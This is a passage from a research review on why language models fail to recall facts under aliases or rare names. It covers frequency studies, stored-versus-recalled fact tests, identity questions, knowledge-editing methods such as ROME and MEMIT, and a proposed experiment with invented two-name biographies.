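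Putting the subject's English name into a question in another language gives more direct evidence. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that this substantially improves both accuracy and agreement between languages. In at least some of the cases where the model had failed, then, it could produce the answer when given the English name.

### Rare words when no fact is needed

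A rare name could also lower accuracy without affecting recall. Models usually split rare words into more tokens, and an unusual string might disrupt how they process the rest of the sentence. If this were the main cause, rare words should lower accuracy by a similar amount in tasks that require no knowledge of an entity.

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) studied the effect of word frequency using a test of grammar. It builds on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. White and Arase generated 67,000 pairs at each of three levels of word frequency, covering 67 types of grammatical contrast. The common words occur about three to 300 times per million words of text, and the rarest occur less than once per five million.

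Rare words made the sentences much less probable, but the models still usually preferred the grammatical one. In the seven models without instruction training, accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower with the rarest words than with the most common ones. Mistral 7B, for example, went from 78.5% to 77.7%. Sentences with the rarest words had 14 tokens on average, compared with about 10 for those with common words. But the decline persisted when White and Arase compared pairs of similar token length, so splitting words into more tokens doesn't explain it.

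Accuracy fell by more than the average on contrasts that require knowledge of a particular word. For example, "Splicers weren't readjusted" is preferable to "Splicers weren't flounced" because one can readjust something but can't normally flounce something. Accuracy on this type of contrast fell by 14 points. Rare words made no difference, or even helped, on some contrasts that depend on visible endings, such as singular and plural agreement.

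Some of the rare pairs were hard for people too. Three native English speakers judged a sample, mostly from the types on which models had declined. On those types, the share of "cannot decide" answers rose from 16% with common words to 33% with the rarest. When White and Arase kept only the pairs on which at least two of the three speakers had chosen the intended sentence, the models' decline shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2.

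This makes it less likely that rare names lower factual accuracy mainly by disrupting the sentence. The largest losses appeared where the model needed to know something about the rare word, which is closer to recalling a fact about a rare name. The comparison is limited, however, because White and Arase changed nouns, verbs and adjectives but not personal names. Both sentences in a pair also usually contain much the same rare words, so any general disruption may affect both and cancel out, whereas a question about a rare name has no second sentence to offset the disruption.

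### Unfamiliar names when the facts are supplied

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, tested names in a setting closer to factual questions. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each text, in which they replaced the names, numbers and dates with invented ones but kept the structure. The models could always read the text, so they didn't need to recall its facts.

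All nine models did worse on the fictitious texts, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points across all questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of them, scored 95.7% on the real texts and 92.3% on the fictitious ones. When the models answered wrongly about a fictitious text, they rarely gave the answer from the real version. Familiar content therefore seems to help a model work with a text, even when the model isn't repeating a remembered answer.

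Tighidet and colleagues then tested whether accuracy fell more when the original names were more frequent. For OLMo 3 7B Think, they averaged the counts of the replaced names in each text and correlated the logarithm of that average with the gap in accuracy between the real and fictitious versions. They found no clear relation, with a correlation of −0.103 (95% confidence interval −0.252 to 0.028).

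This null result doesn't contradict RedirectQA, because Nishida and colleagues measured whether a model recalled a fact, while Tighidet and colleagues measured how much accuracy changed when the model could read the fact. Tighidet and colleagues say their result doesn't rule out that exposure in training has an influence. Their 100 topics were all famous, so the study probably left out the rarest names, and it averaged over all the names in a text, which hides differences between them.

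The gap in accuracy also came partly from the invented numbers and dates, whose effect has no obvious connection with the frequency of names. In a separate comparison, Tighidet and colleagues replaced only the names in 400 questions whose answers stayed the same. OLMo 3 7B Instruct lost 3.8 points, but OLMo 3 7B Think, the model in the frequency analysis, lost only 1.3, which could be due to chance. If replacing the names had little effect on that model, the frequency of the names can explain little of its gap in accuracy.

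## Telling a missing fact from one the name fails to bring up

When a model gets David Guetta's occupation right but Jack Back's wrong, it may never have learned that the two names belong to the same man, or it may have learned this but not use it. When it gets the occupation wrong under both names, researchers need other tests to find out whether the model lacks the fact or has stored it but doesn't recall it.

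### Stored facts and recalled facts

Calderon and colleagues use WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles, to separate facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. To check whether a model has stored a fact, they recreate the conditions in which the model probably learned it. They give the model the article's text up to just before the answer, usually about 100 words, and have it complete the statement. In another version, a direct question replaces the last sentence of the text. The model has to do both without step-by-step reasoning, since reasoning might let it work out a fact it had not stored.

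To check recall, they ask about the fact without supplying the article. If the fact is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the direct question is where Oasis first played, and the reverse question is which band first played at the Boardwalk. Each comes in two phrasings, which makes four questions. The model answers each task and question eight times, and its grade is

g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

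A fact counts as encoded, or stored, if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks that supply the article's text. It counts as known only if g is above 0.5 on all four questions. Asking the questions both with and without reasoning gives five profiles.

| Profile | Stored | Known without reasoning | Known with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
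| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Yes or no |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

The strongest of the 13 models tested, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% of them without reasoning. When models designed for reasoning used it, they recovered 40 to 65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, but only 5 to 20% of the facts they had not stored. This difference suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model find a stored fact rather than deduce a new one.

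Gemini 3 Pro had trouble with rare facts mainly because it failed to recall them, not because it hadn't stored them. It had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least viewed. Smaller models had more trouble with storage. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% as the models grew from one billion to 27 billion parameters, while recall failures became a larger share of the remaining errors.

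Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, because a model counts as having stored a fact if it passes one of two completions, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. Suppose a model passed each completion and each question independently with a probability of 0.9. It would appear to have stored 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but to know only 66% (0.9⁴), even though the questions were no harder than the completions. In practice, a model tends to pass or fail the questions about a fact together, which makes this effect smaller. Even so, the 25 to 33% is not the share of individual questions that the models get wrong.

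Calderon and colleagues varied the phrasing and direction of the questions but not the name of the entity, so we can only infer from their results how aliases affect recall. They argue that recall gets worse when a question departs from the text in which the model learned the fact. An alias that rarely appears in such text would be another departure, so many failures under aliases may well involve facts the model has stored. But not every departure matters, since changing the phrasing made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. Those tests compared overall results, though, and could have missed changes in individual answers. Researchers could test aliases fairly easily with WikiProfile by keeping the completion tasks and asking the direct questions under another name.

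Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that reasoning can bring up simple facts that a model otherwise almost never produces. The model can write down related facts, which help it reach the answer, but if it invents one, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. For example, a model asked about Jack Back will probably get his occupation wrong if it starts by writing that he is an American actor.

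If a model fails to recall a fact with reasoning switched on, that doesn't prove the fact is missing, either. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, reasoning models don't reason in the way that best helps recall, and that further training can improve this.

### The direction of a fact

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that go from B to A, which they called the reversal curse. WikiProfile shows a milder version. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts from direct questions and 74% from reverse ones. Reasoning reduced this gap from nine points to two.

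The gap also disappeared when the models only had to choose from four answers. Nine of the 13 models then did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well in both directions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the association in both directions but had trouble producing the answer in one.

A model may also learn the link between two names in only one direction. Articles about David Guetta may mention that he records as Jack Back, but few texts start with Jack Back and then identify him. A model could therefore list "Jack Back" among Guetta's pseudonyms but fail to answer "Guetta" when asked who Jack Back is. A question that uses only the alias requires the model to get from the alias to the main name, and the training text probably supports that direction less well.

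*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* presents evidence that how often entities occur affects which direction of a fact a model recognizes. The researchers used relations that hold both ways, such as being siblings. OLMo 2 13B accepted that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. The main experiment tested OLMo 2 32B and used Dolma to estimate how often each entity occurs. The table shows how often the model correctly answered "Yes" when one entity occurred at least 100,000 times and the other no more than about 1,000 times.

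| Relation | Facts | Frequent entity first | Rare entity first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married to | 1,005 | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Sibling of | 1,707 | 78.6% | 67.5% |
| Twinned with (towns) | 894 | 17.6% | 11.0% |
| Borders on | 12,718 | 14.7% | 14.1% |

The difference for borders could be due to chance, but the other three differences are statistically significant. When both entities were frequent, the order made no significant difference for any relation. For marriages, the model accepted 66.6% of the facts in one order and 67.3% in the other. The researchers suggest that frequent entities usually come first in the sentences that models learn from.

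These percentages come only from true statements, so a tendency to answer "Yes" whenever a famous name came first, whether or not the statement was true, would produce the same differences. WikiProfile's multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because a model has to choose an answer rather than accept one. Models did no worse on these questions in the reverse direction. However, WikiProfile did not single out pairs with very different frequencies, so the two results are compatible.

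The study also measures the frequency of each entity rather than each name, by adding up the counts for all of the entity's names. The researchers asked each question with up to six names for each of the two entities, for up to 36 combinations. They counted a fact as recognised if any combination produced the right answer. This rule hides every case in which the model accepted a fact under one name and rejected it under another. Sorting the same answers by name would reveal those cases.

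### Right answers inside a model that answers wrongly

A model processes a prompt in a series of layers. Each layer updates long lists of numbers, and the final result determines the next token. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) gave 500 PopQA questions to each of eight open models with one to eight billion parameters. When a model answered wrongly, they checked whether the first token of the right answer had scored higher in the middle layers than up to eight wrong answers of the same type.

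One of their methods was a probe, a small program trained to pick out right answers from a model's internal numbers. It found the right answer in 27 to 31% of the failures, depending on the model. A control probe, trained with randomly chosen answers marked as right, did so in only 10 to 15%, so chance doesn't fully explain the result. But two other methods often picked out different failures, and all three agreed on only 10 to 16%. Which answers seem to be present inside a model therefore depends partly on how researchers look for them.

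Another experiment comes closer to testing names. Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 cases per model in which the model answered a question correctly in one prompt format but not in another. They copied the internal numbers from the successful prompt into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the layers. This produced the right first token in 56 to 89% of the failing cases, compared with 0 to 12% when the numbers came from a successful prompt about a different question. The successful format had evidently brought up something specific to the fact.

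Ruscio and Thompson did not vary the names in this experiment, but researchers could repeat it with a canonical name and an alias in place of the two formats. The results also concern only the first token of the answer. When Ruscio and Thompson artificially strengthened the right first token in the failing cases, the model completed only 31 to 38% of the answers correctly. They warn that detecting an answer inside a model is not evidence of a belief.

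### Whether the model connects the two names

The most direct way to find out whether a model connects two names is to ask it whether they refer to the same entity. Nishida and colleagues did this with Pythia-12B, asking, for example, whether "NYT" is an initialism for "The New York Times". For each true pair, they made two false ones, one by changing a character at random and the other by substituting a similar entity.

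Pythia-12B was right about 33.4% of the true pairs and 71.1% of the false ones. It in effect said "yes" to 28.9% of the false pairs, almost as often as to the true ones, so its answers barely depended on whether the names matched. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true and false pairs, was 52.2%, while a model that always answered "no" would score 50%.

This is weak evidence that the model lacks the links. Pythia-12B is an old model that wasn't trained to follow instructions, and it may handle yes-or-no questions badly on any subject. Some of the false pairs are also questionable, because a name with a random wrong letter is arguably a misspelling, which is what some of the questions ask about. In the pilot with 14,489 pairs, the same model kept about 60% of its correct answers when an alias replaced the canonical name, so it can evidently answer many questions from an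 alias even though it does badly when asked about the names themselves.

Newer models do better, but they differ greatly in how readily they answer "yes". Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, tested five models on 601 pairs of names, each consisting of a person's canonical name and an alias. To make false pairs, they matched each person with someone else, usually of the same occupation, such as Lady Gaga with Reese Witherspoon. The table gives results for English questions with names in Latin letters.

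| Model | Accepted true pairs | Rejected false pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98.1% | 41.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.3% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 93.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 68.1% | 99.3% |
| Sarvam-M 24B | 87.6% | 97.2% |

Gemma 2 accepts almost every true pair, but it also accepts most of the false ones, so its high score on true pairs doesn't show that it recognises the aliases. Qwen 2.5 tends to reject pairs, including true ones, so its "no" is weak evidence that it hasn't learned the link. Its answers also depended on the script. When the English questions had the names in Devanagari, which is used for Hindi and Marathi, Qwen accepted only 28.2% of the true pairs.

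Gopal and colleagues showed that Qwen still contained much of the information. With Marathi questions and Devanagari names, its balanced accuracy on 120 test pairs was 52.5%, almost the same as Pythia's. When they raised the score of "yes" by the same amount for every pair, balanced accuracy rose to 87.9%. Qwen had scored "yes" higher for true pairs than for false ones, but usually not high enough to answer "yes".

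Some of this success may reflect spelling rather than knowledge of the people. A program that compared only the letters and tokens in the two names scored 93.3% on the same pairs. Its score fell to 79.6% when Gopal and colleagues chose false pairs with more similar names, while a probe of Qwen's internal numbers still reached 90.8%. A good identity test therefore needs false pairs whose names are as similar as those in the true pairs.

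### Matching two drug names and using the match

In a multiple-choice test by Gallifant and colleagues, larger models matched brand and generic drug names almost perfectly, though they only had to recognise the right name, not produce it. Most of them still did worse on medical questions with brand names than with generic ones, so a model that can match two names won't necessarily perform equally well with both.

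In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) found a more striking failure to use the match between two names. They gave five models 50 requests that treated two names for the same drug as different drugs, such as a request to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47. Llama 3 70B refused most often, but still only 21 times.

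The researchers then told the models that they could refuse and hinted that they should recall how the names are related. With both changes, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 requests and correctly explained that the names meant the same drug. Llama 3 8B usually refused too, but without giving the right reason. The failures to refuse were partly due to the models' tendency to do what a user asks, so they don't measure recall. But they show that a model can match two names in one task and treat them as different things in another.

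### Four questions about one fact

A researcher can narrow down the cause of a failure by asking four questions about the same fact. For the invented singer who was born in Bergen, they are:

1. In what city was Vesna Quill born?
2. In what city was Greta Almonsen born?
3. Are Vesna Quill and Greta Almonsen the same person?
4. Greta Almonsen is also known as Vesna Quill. In what city was Greta Almonsen born?

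Each question needs a new conversation. Otherwise, the model could copy an earlier answer or learn from the identity question that the names are connected. The table covers every pattern of answers, where Oslo stands for any wrong city.

| Vesna Quill | Greta Almonsen | Same person? | Almonsen, identity stated | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen | Bergen | Yes | Bergen | Both names bring up the fact. |
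| Bergen | Bergen | No | Bergen | The model learned the fact under each name without connecting them, or it has the link but tends to answer "no". |
| Bergen | Oslo | No | Bergen | The link is missing or out of reach, and supplying it is enough. |
| Bergen | Oslo | Yes | Bergen | The model recognises the link when it gets both names but doesn't use it when it gets only the alias. |
| Bergen | Oslo | Yes or no | Oslo | Something besides the link interferes, such as a misleading clue in the alias. |
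| Bergen | Bergen | Yes or no | Oslo | The added sentence disrupts recall that works from either name. |
| Oslo | Bergen | Yes or no | Bergen or Oslo | The alias is the better route to the fact. |
| Oslo | Oslo | Yes or no | Bergen | The two names together bring up a fact that neither does alone. |
| Oslo | Oslo | Yes or no | Oslo | The fact is missing, or none of these prompts reaches it. |

If every answer about the birthplace is wrong, the researcher can try WikiProfile's methods, either by giving the model a biography of Quill that stops just before her birthplace or by repeating the questions and letting the model reason before it answers. If either method reliably produces Bergen, the model had probably stored the fact. A single correct answer to any question in the table could be a lucky guess, so it is better to ask each question several times and go by the majority.

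The identity question is the least reliable of the four, since a "yes" means little from a model like Gemma 2 and a "no" means little from one like Qwen 2.5. The researcher also has to ask about false pairs, such as Quill and another Norwegian singer. An open question, such as what stage name Greta Almonsen uses, helps too. A model that answers "yes" to the identity question but can't produce "Vesna Quill" recognises the link only when given both names. This would explain why the alias alone fails to bring up Bergen.

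Telling the model that the two names refer to the same entity makes the question much easier, because the prompt then contains the canonical name, which may be enough for the model to recall the answer. Any added sentence can also change an uncertain answer, so the researcher should count the failures that an irrelevant sentence of the same length corrects, and subtract that count from the number corrected by linking the names.

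No published study appears to have asked all four questions about the same facts. The closest equivalent to stating the identity comes from work on translation. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* tested 12 models on 2,619 facts in 17 languages, adding the subject's English name in brackets after its name in the language of the question. Average accuracy rose from 43% to 56% for OLMo 2 13B, which learned mostly from English text, but only from 73% to 76% for the more multilingual Gemma 3 12B. The benefit may therefore depend on how well a model already connects the names.

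The same study shows that linking an entity's names across two languages is not enough for a model to recall a fact in both. The researchers had each model translate the names of the subjects and the answers between languages. For nearly every fact and pair of languages, Gemma 3 12B got at least one of these translations right, but it gave the correct answer in both languages only 64% of the time. When a model got none of the translations right, it answered correctly in both languages less than 10% of the time.

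The four questions also can't show whether a model stores one copy of a fact or several. Suppose a model answers Oslo when asked about Greta Almonsen, but Bergen once the prompt identifies her as Vesna Quill. This could happen with name-indexed storage if the model had stored the fact only under "Vesna Quill", or with shared storage if it could retrieve its single copy from "Vesna Quill" but not from "Greta Almonsen".

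## Teaching a fact under one name and asking under another

Correlations can't show how a model stores facts, because the number of mentions, the links between names and the variety of wordings tend to rise together in ordinary training text. An experiment can separate them by teaching the model a new fact under only one name. Suppose researchers teach a model that Vesna Quill, the invented singer, has moved to Lisbon, and then ask where Greta Almonsen lives. No text connects Almonsen with Lisbon, so a correct answer that isn't a lucky guess has to come through some connection between the two names.

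Most tests of this kind use knowledge editing, a group of methods for changing a model's answer about one fact without retraining it from scratch. Developers might use it to update which team Lionel Messi plays for. Researchers have added aliases to their tests of these methods mainly to check whether an edit works properly, but the results are also evidence about how models connect names.

### Two early tests with opposite results

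Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced RippleEdits, a set of 4,000 edits with questions about what should change as a result of each one. Half of the edits are real recent facts and half are deliberately false. The "subject aliasing" test changes a fact under one name and asks about it under an alias from Wikidata. For example, after an edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should also name that brother when asked about Prince Roger Nelson. Accuracy on this test was at least 86.8% for every combination of model and editing method, much higher than on most other tests.

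Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, ran a similar test called "subject replace", in which some of the same methods scored much lower. They used 293 questions, with aliases from Wikidata or, where Wikidata had no entry, synonyms written by GPT-4. One question replaced the gene name "PRDM16" with "PR domain containing 16". The table gives their results for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that both studies tested.

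| Method | How it makes the edit | New answer when the question is reworded | New answer under an alias | Answers about similar entities left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | Trains one layer on the new fact | 49% | 73% | 1% |
| T-Patcher | Adds a few artificial neurons to the last layer | 95% | 97% | 8% |
| IKE | Puts the new fact and some worked examples in the prompt | 100% | 89% | 36% |
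| MEND | Uses a helper network to calculate changes to the parameters | 98% | 42% | 94% |
| ROME | Rewrites part of one layer | 95% | 37% | 94% |
| MEMIT | Rewrites parts of several layers | 87% | 28% | 97% |
| SERAC | Keeps edits outside the model and looks them up | 90% | 18% | 99% |

ROME's edits held when the question was reworded but usually failed when it used an alias for the subject. This suggests that the new name causes most of the alias failures, though the comparison is not exact, because the two tests use different questions and some alias questions are also reworded. Yao and colleagues conclude that SERAC, MEND, ROME and MEMIT adapt to one expression for the subject and do not generalise to the subject itself.

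They also say that FT-L, IKE and T-Patcher perform very well with aliases, but the last column casts doubt on this. It comes from another dataset, CounterFact, where the researchers checked whether an edit also changed answers about similar entities. With T-Patcher, 92% of those answers changed. All three methods with high alias scores did badly on this check, and all four with low scores did well. A method that also changes answers about other entities will pass an alias test whether or not the model links the two names, so the test needs a control question with an unrelated name in place of the alias.

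The two studies also chose their questions differently, which may explain much of the conflict over ROME and MEMIT. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked under the original name, and only test questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. For a changed fact, the model had to have given the old answer under the alias, so they left out aliases from which it couldn't recall the fact in the first place. They also scored more leniently, accepting the right answer anywhere in the model's next 20 tokens.

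### Newer alias tests

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UNIEDIT*, built a much larger set of 311,142 edits from 25 fields, such as astronomy and law. Some of the edits include the alias in the sentence that teaches the fact. One states that geotechnical engineering, "also known as geotechnics", is a branch of construction engineering, and the test question is about geotechnics. Success on such a question shows that the editing method can use a link stated in the edit, but not that the model already had that link.

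UniEdit's overall scores combine aliases with paraphrases, reversed facts and questions that need several steps. ROME raised GPT-J's overall score from 33% to 45%, but Llama 3.1 8B's stayed at about 51%. The scores before editing are high partly because the researchers count most answers as right if each token is among the model's five most probable. SERAC, the worst method on aliases in 2023, reached 81% and 84% on the two models. It had trained on UniEdit's examples, and its score depends on a separate program that decides whether a question concerns one of the stored edits.

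In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) introduce MEGA, a method that shifts the model's activations while it processes a question and leaves its parameters unchanged. They compared MEGA with five other methods on 120 edits from RippleEdits about well-known entities, and they report alias scores separately. SAKE, the one method not in the table above, works like MEGA but only at the last layer.

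| Method | GPT-2 XL: edits that worked | GPT-2 XL: alias score | Llama 2 7B: edits that worked | Llama 2 7B: alias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training one layer | 30% | 25% | 48% | 24% |
| ROME | 96% | 53% | 99% | 73% |
| MEMIT | 55% | 22% | 98% | 79% |
| IKE | 96% | 1% | 93% | 5% |
| SAKE | 45% | 70% | 47% | 63% |
| MEGA | 80% | 64% | 82% | 64% |

These scores are difficult to interpret. IKE states the new fact in the prompt, yet its alias score was 89% in 2023 and 1% to 5% here. Aliases alone can't explain such a large difference, so the set-up or the scoring must matter a great deal. SAKE also did better under aliases than under the original name, which would be strange if both columns covered the same edits. In a further test, two versions of the steering method had perfect alias scores although only 2% and 5% of their edits had worked. Perhaps the alias score covers only some of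 the edits, in which case a perfect score could be based on very few.

None of the four studies directly asked the models whether the two names refer to the same entity.

| Study | Check before the edit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | The model had to answer the alias question correctly | Shows that the alias worked for that fact, but leaves out the harder aliases |
| Yao and colleagues | The model had to rank the original fact's answer among its top ten choices | Does not cover the alias, so a failure may mean that the model never knew it |
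| UniEdit | No alias check described | Some edits supply the link themselves |
| Cao and colleagues | No alias check described | A failure may mean that the model never knew the alias |

### How MEMIT looks up a name

How MEMIT edits a model helps explain why an edit can depend on a name. *MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) describes how MEMIT changes parts of the model called MLP layers. Each layer does two calculations in a row. MEMIT treats the list of numbers produced by the first as a key and the layer's output as a value, so the second calculation works like a lookup table from keys to values.

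To edit a fact, MEMIT first runs the model on a sentence such as "John Smith's father is Bob" and reads off the key at the last token of the subject's name. A GPT-style model reads from left to right, so this key depends only on the name and any words before it. MEMIT then searches for a value that would make the model continue with the right answer. Finally, it changes the table so that the key produces that value:

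W = W₀ + (V − W₀K) Kᵀ (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The matrices W₀ and W are the old and new tables. The columns of K and V are the keys and values for all the edits made at once. C represents the model's existing knowledge, which the change should disturb as little as possible.

This causes a problem when several edits share a subject. If one edit says that John Smith plays basketball and another that John Smith comes from England, both have the same key k but need different values, v₁ and v₂. A table can return only one value for each key. Working through the formula for these two edits gives

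Wk = W₀k + (2a / (1 + 2a)) × (v̄ − W₀k)

where a = kᵀC⁻¹k and v̄ is the average of v₁ and v₂. The output moves from its old value towards the average of the two new ones, so neither edit gets the value it needs.

Dong and colleagues measured the damage using 100 false facts about "John Smith" and a second version that gave each fact a different person's name. When they made all 100 edits at once, MEMIT succeeded on 99% to 100% of the facts with different names, but on only 27% to 38% of those about John Smith, depending on the model. Success fell sharply even with two edits to the same name. Ordinary training of one layer, which does not use this lookup, did about equally well on both versions.

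Their solution, MEMIT-Merge, searches for a single value that works for all the facts about a subject. One value can work because later layers can still use the rest of the sentence to determine whether it concerns a sport or a country. In batches where MEMIT succeeded on about half of the edits, MEMIT-Merge succeeded on more than 90%. With all 100 facts, its success rate was only 51% to 71%.

The collisions depend on the name rather than the person. Edits about two different men called John Smith would also collide if the same words came before the name. Edits made under "Vesna Quill" and "Greta Almonsen" would have different keys unless earlier layers had turned the two names into similar numbers. An edit made under "Vesna Quill" will therefore affect what the model recalls under "Greta Almonsen" only to the extent that the model produces similar keys for both.

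### Edited facts and facts from pretraining

MEMIT doesn't show that models store facts by name, because people designed the lookup it uses. Pretraining adjusts all of a model's layers over billions of passages, some of which use both names, while MEMIT changes only a few layers (3 to 8 out of 28 in GPT-J) based on one sentence. If the model connects the two names only in later layers, an edit could fail to change the model's answers under the alias even though both names lead to the same stored facts.

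An edit can also leave the old fact in place. Suppose a model stores a single copy of the fact that the singer lives in Oslo and can recall it from both names. An edit under "Vesna Quill" might make that name produce Lisbon without changing the stored fact, so the model would still answer Oslo for "Greta Almonsen". The answers would then differ only because of the edit. Cao and colleagues mention earlier research on a related problem, which found that the place where a fact seems to originate in a model is a poor guide to where an edit will work.

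Success under an alias is better evidence, provided that the edit doesn't also affect unrelated names and that the two names share few words. If using ROME to change the answer for a singer's stage name also changes it for a very different birth name, the model must already connect the two names in some way. ROME's success rates of 37% in 2023 and 73% on Llama 2 suggest that this happens fairly often, which is hard to explain if facts are stored separately under each name. But neither study reports how many of its aliases resembled the original name, and an alias can contain the original name, as "Prince Roger Nelson" contains "Prince".

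Results from methods that don't change the parameters are even weaker evidence about storage. IKE's score measures how well a model uses a fact given in its prompt. The scores of SERAC, SAKE and MEGA depend partly on an added program that checks whether an edit applies to the question.

### Controlled biographies

A more direct approach is to control what the model learns in pretraining. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. The paper's first version (2023) describes 100,000 of these people, whose details the researchers drew at random. A typical biography gives the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work in six sentences. Since no real text mentions these people, the researchers know exactly how often and in what words the model has seen each fact.

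They trained the model on everyone's biography and taught it to answer questions about some of the people. They then tested it on the same kinds of question about the others, whose details it had seen only in their biographies. A companion paper, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2023), reports an average accuracy of 9.7% when each person had one biography and 96.6% when each had five, with different wordings and the sentences in random order.

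The model trained on one biography per person had memorised the text but usually couldn't recall a fact when given the person's name. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when the biographies were reworded enough in training, a simple program could read a person's details from the model's internal numbers at that person's name. Without the rewording, the information was spread over other words in the biography. Further training on questions did not solve the problem. Mixing questions into the original training raised accuracy above 85%, even for single biographies, but the companion paper compares this to studying for a test because the model learns from the questions first.

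These experiments suggest another reason why models recall facts poorly under rare aliases. A birth name may appear mostly in one stock phrase, such as "born Greta Almonsen in Bergen", while a stage name appears in many kinds of sentences. The variety of wordings may matter more than the number of mentions. Nishida and colleagues counted the mentions of each name but not the variety of sentences around them, so their frequency results can't separate the two effects.

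However, this work does not test aliases. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), a follow-up on how models learn these biographies, also gives each person a single, unique name.

### An experiment with two names per person

Researchers could test aliases directly with biographies in which each invented person has two names. The names should share no words and be drawn at random, so that they give no clue to the facts. In the existing biographies, most details have between 100 and 1,000 possible values, so a blind guess at one of these details would be right at most about 1% of the time.

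Each person would have three of the six facts stated only under the first name and the other three only under the second. The researchers would then ask for all six under both names. Questions that use the same name as the training text show whether the model learned the fact and can answer from that name. Questions that use the other name show whether the fact carries over. If s is the accuracy with the same name, c the accuracy with the other name and g the rate of lucky guesses, then

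transfer = (c − g) / (s − g)

If a model scores 95% when asked under the name used in teaching and 48% when asked under the other name, and the guess rate is 1%, its transfer is 0.5.

The experiment would mainly vary the number of sentences that link the names, such as "Vesna Quill was born Greta Almonsen". People in different groups could have 0, 1, 5, 25 or 125 of these sentences each. The sentences should be worded in many ways and appear in separate documents from the facts. Each name should come first in some of them, so that a model can't fail merely because it learned the link in one direction. Another group should have sentences that mention two different people together, such as "Vesna Quill sang with Marta Dahl". If facts carried over between those names too, the model would be responding to names that occur together rather than to the statement that they belong to one person.

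Several other things need separate control:

- *Name frequency.* Some sentences should mention a person without stating any of the tested facts. By adding these under one name, the researchers can change how common that name is while the number of times the text states each fact stays the same.
- *Fact frequency.* *Physics of Language Models* (2024), another paper in the same series, counts how many times a model sees each fact in training, whatever the wording. The same count could be kept separately for each name.
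- *Wording.* That paper's dataset has 50 sentence templates for each type of fact. One group could see a name 50 times in one template and another group 50 times in different ones, which would separate variety from frequency.
- *Experience with aliases.* A model trained only on invented text has no reason to treat "was born Greta Almonsen" as a sign that facts carry over. It would need other people whose facts appear under both names, or the researchers could start from a model that has already learned from ordinary text.

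The model should answer without written reasoning, because it could use that reasoning to reach the fact through the person's other name. It should also answer separate identity questions, because a failure to carry over a fact is much more informative when the model can give the right stage name for a birth name.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The last column of the table covers a second stage, which uses people whose facts appeared in the training text under both names. The researchers would continue training the model on a new value for one of these facts, worded in many different ways but always using the first name, and then ask the model about that fact using the second name.

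| Hypothesis | No linking sentences | Many linking sentences | Fact stated more often under the first name | Fact later changed under the first name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-indexed storage | The second name gives only lucky guesses | Still only lucky guesses | No benefit for the second name | The second name keeps the old answer |
| Entity-indexed storage | Only lucky guesses, since the model can't know that the names belong together | The second name does as well as the first | Both names benefit equally | Both names give the new answer |
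| Shared storage with name-dependent access | Only lucky guesses | The second name does better than guessing, but worse when it is rare or has few links | Both names benefit, but usually the first more | The second name gives the new answer when it reaches the fact |

The experiment could also test the two claims about frequency. To test the strong claim, researchers could add mentions under the first name only and check whether answers under the second improve. To test the weak claim, they could move mentions from the first name to the second, keeping the total unchanged. Both claims could fail if the variety of wordings explains the whole effect.

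A correct answer under the second name would be ambiguous, because a model that stores facts separately under each name could silently recall the first name and then the fact. If it can produce the first name from the second for 80% of people, and the fact from the first name for 90%, this route would succeed about 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), assuming the two steps fail independently. Transfer well above that rate would suggest a more direct connection.

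The second stage helps here too, because with name-indexed storage the second name would have its own copy of the fact and the model would not need the detour. If the answer under the second name changed along with the answer under the first, that would be strong evidence for a shared copy. An unchanged answer would be weaker evidence for separate copies, since further training, like an edit, might attach the new answer to the first name and leave a shared copy unchanged.

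## Checking inside the model whether two names lead to one representation

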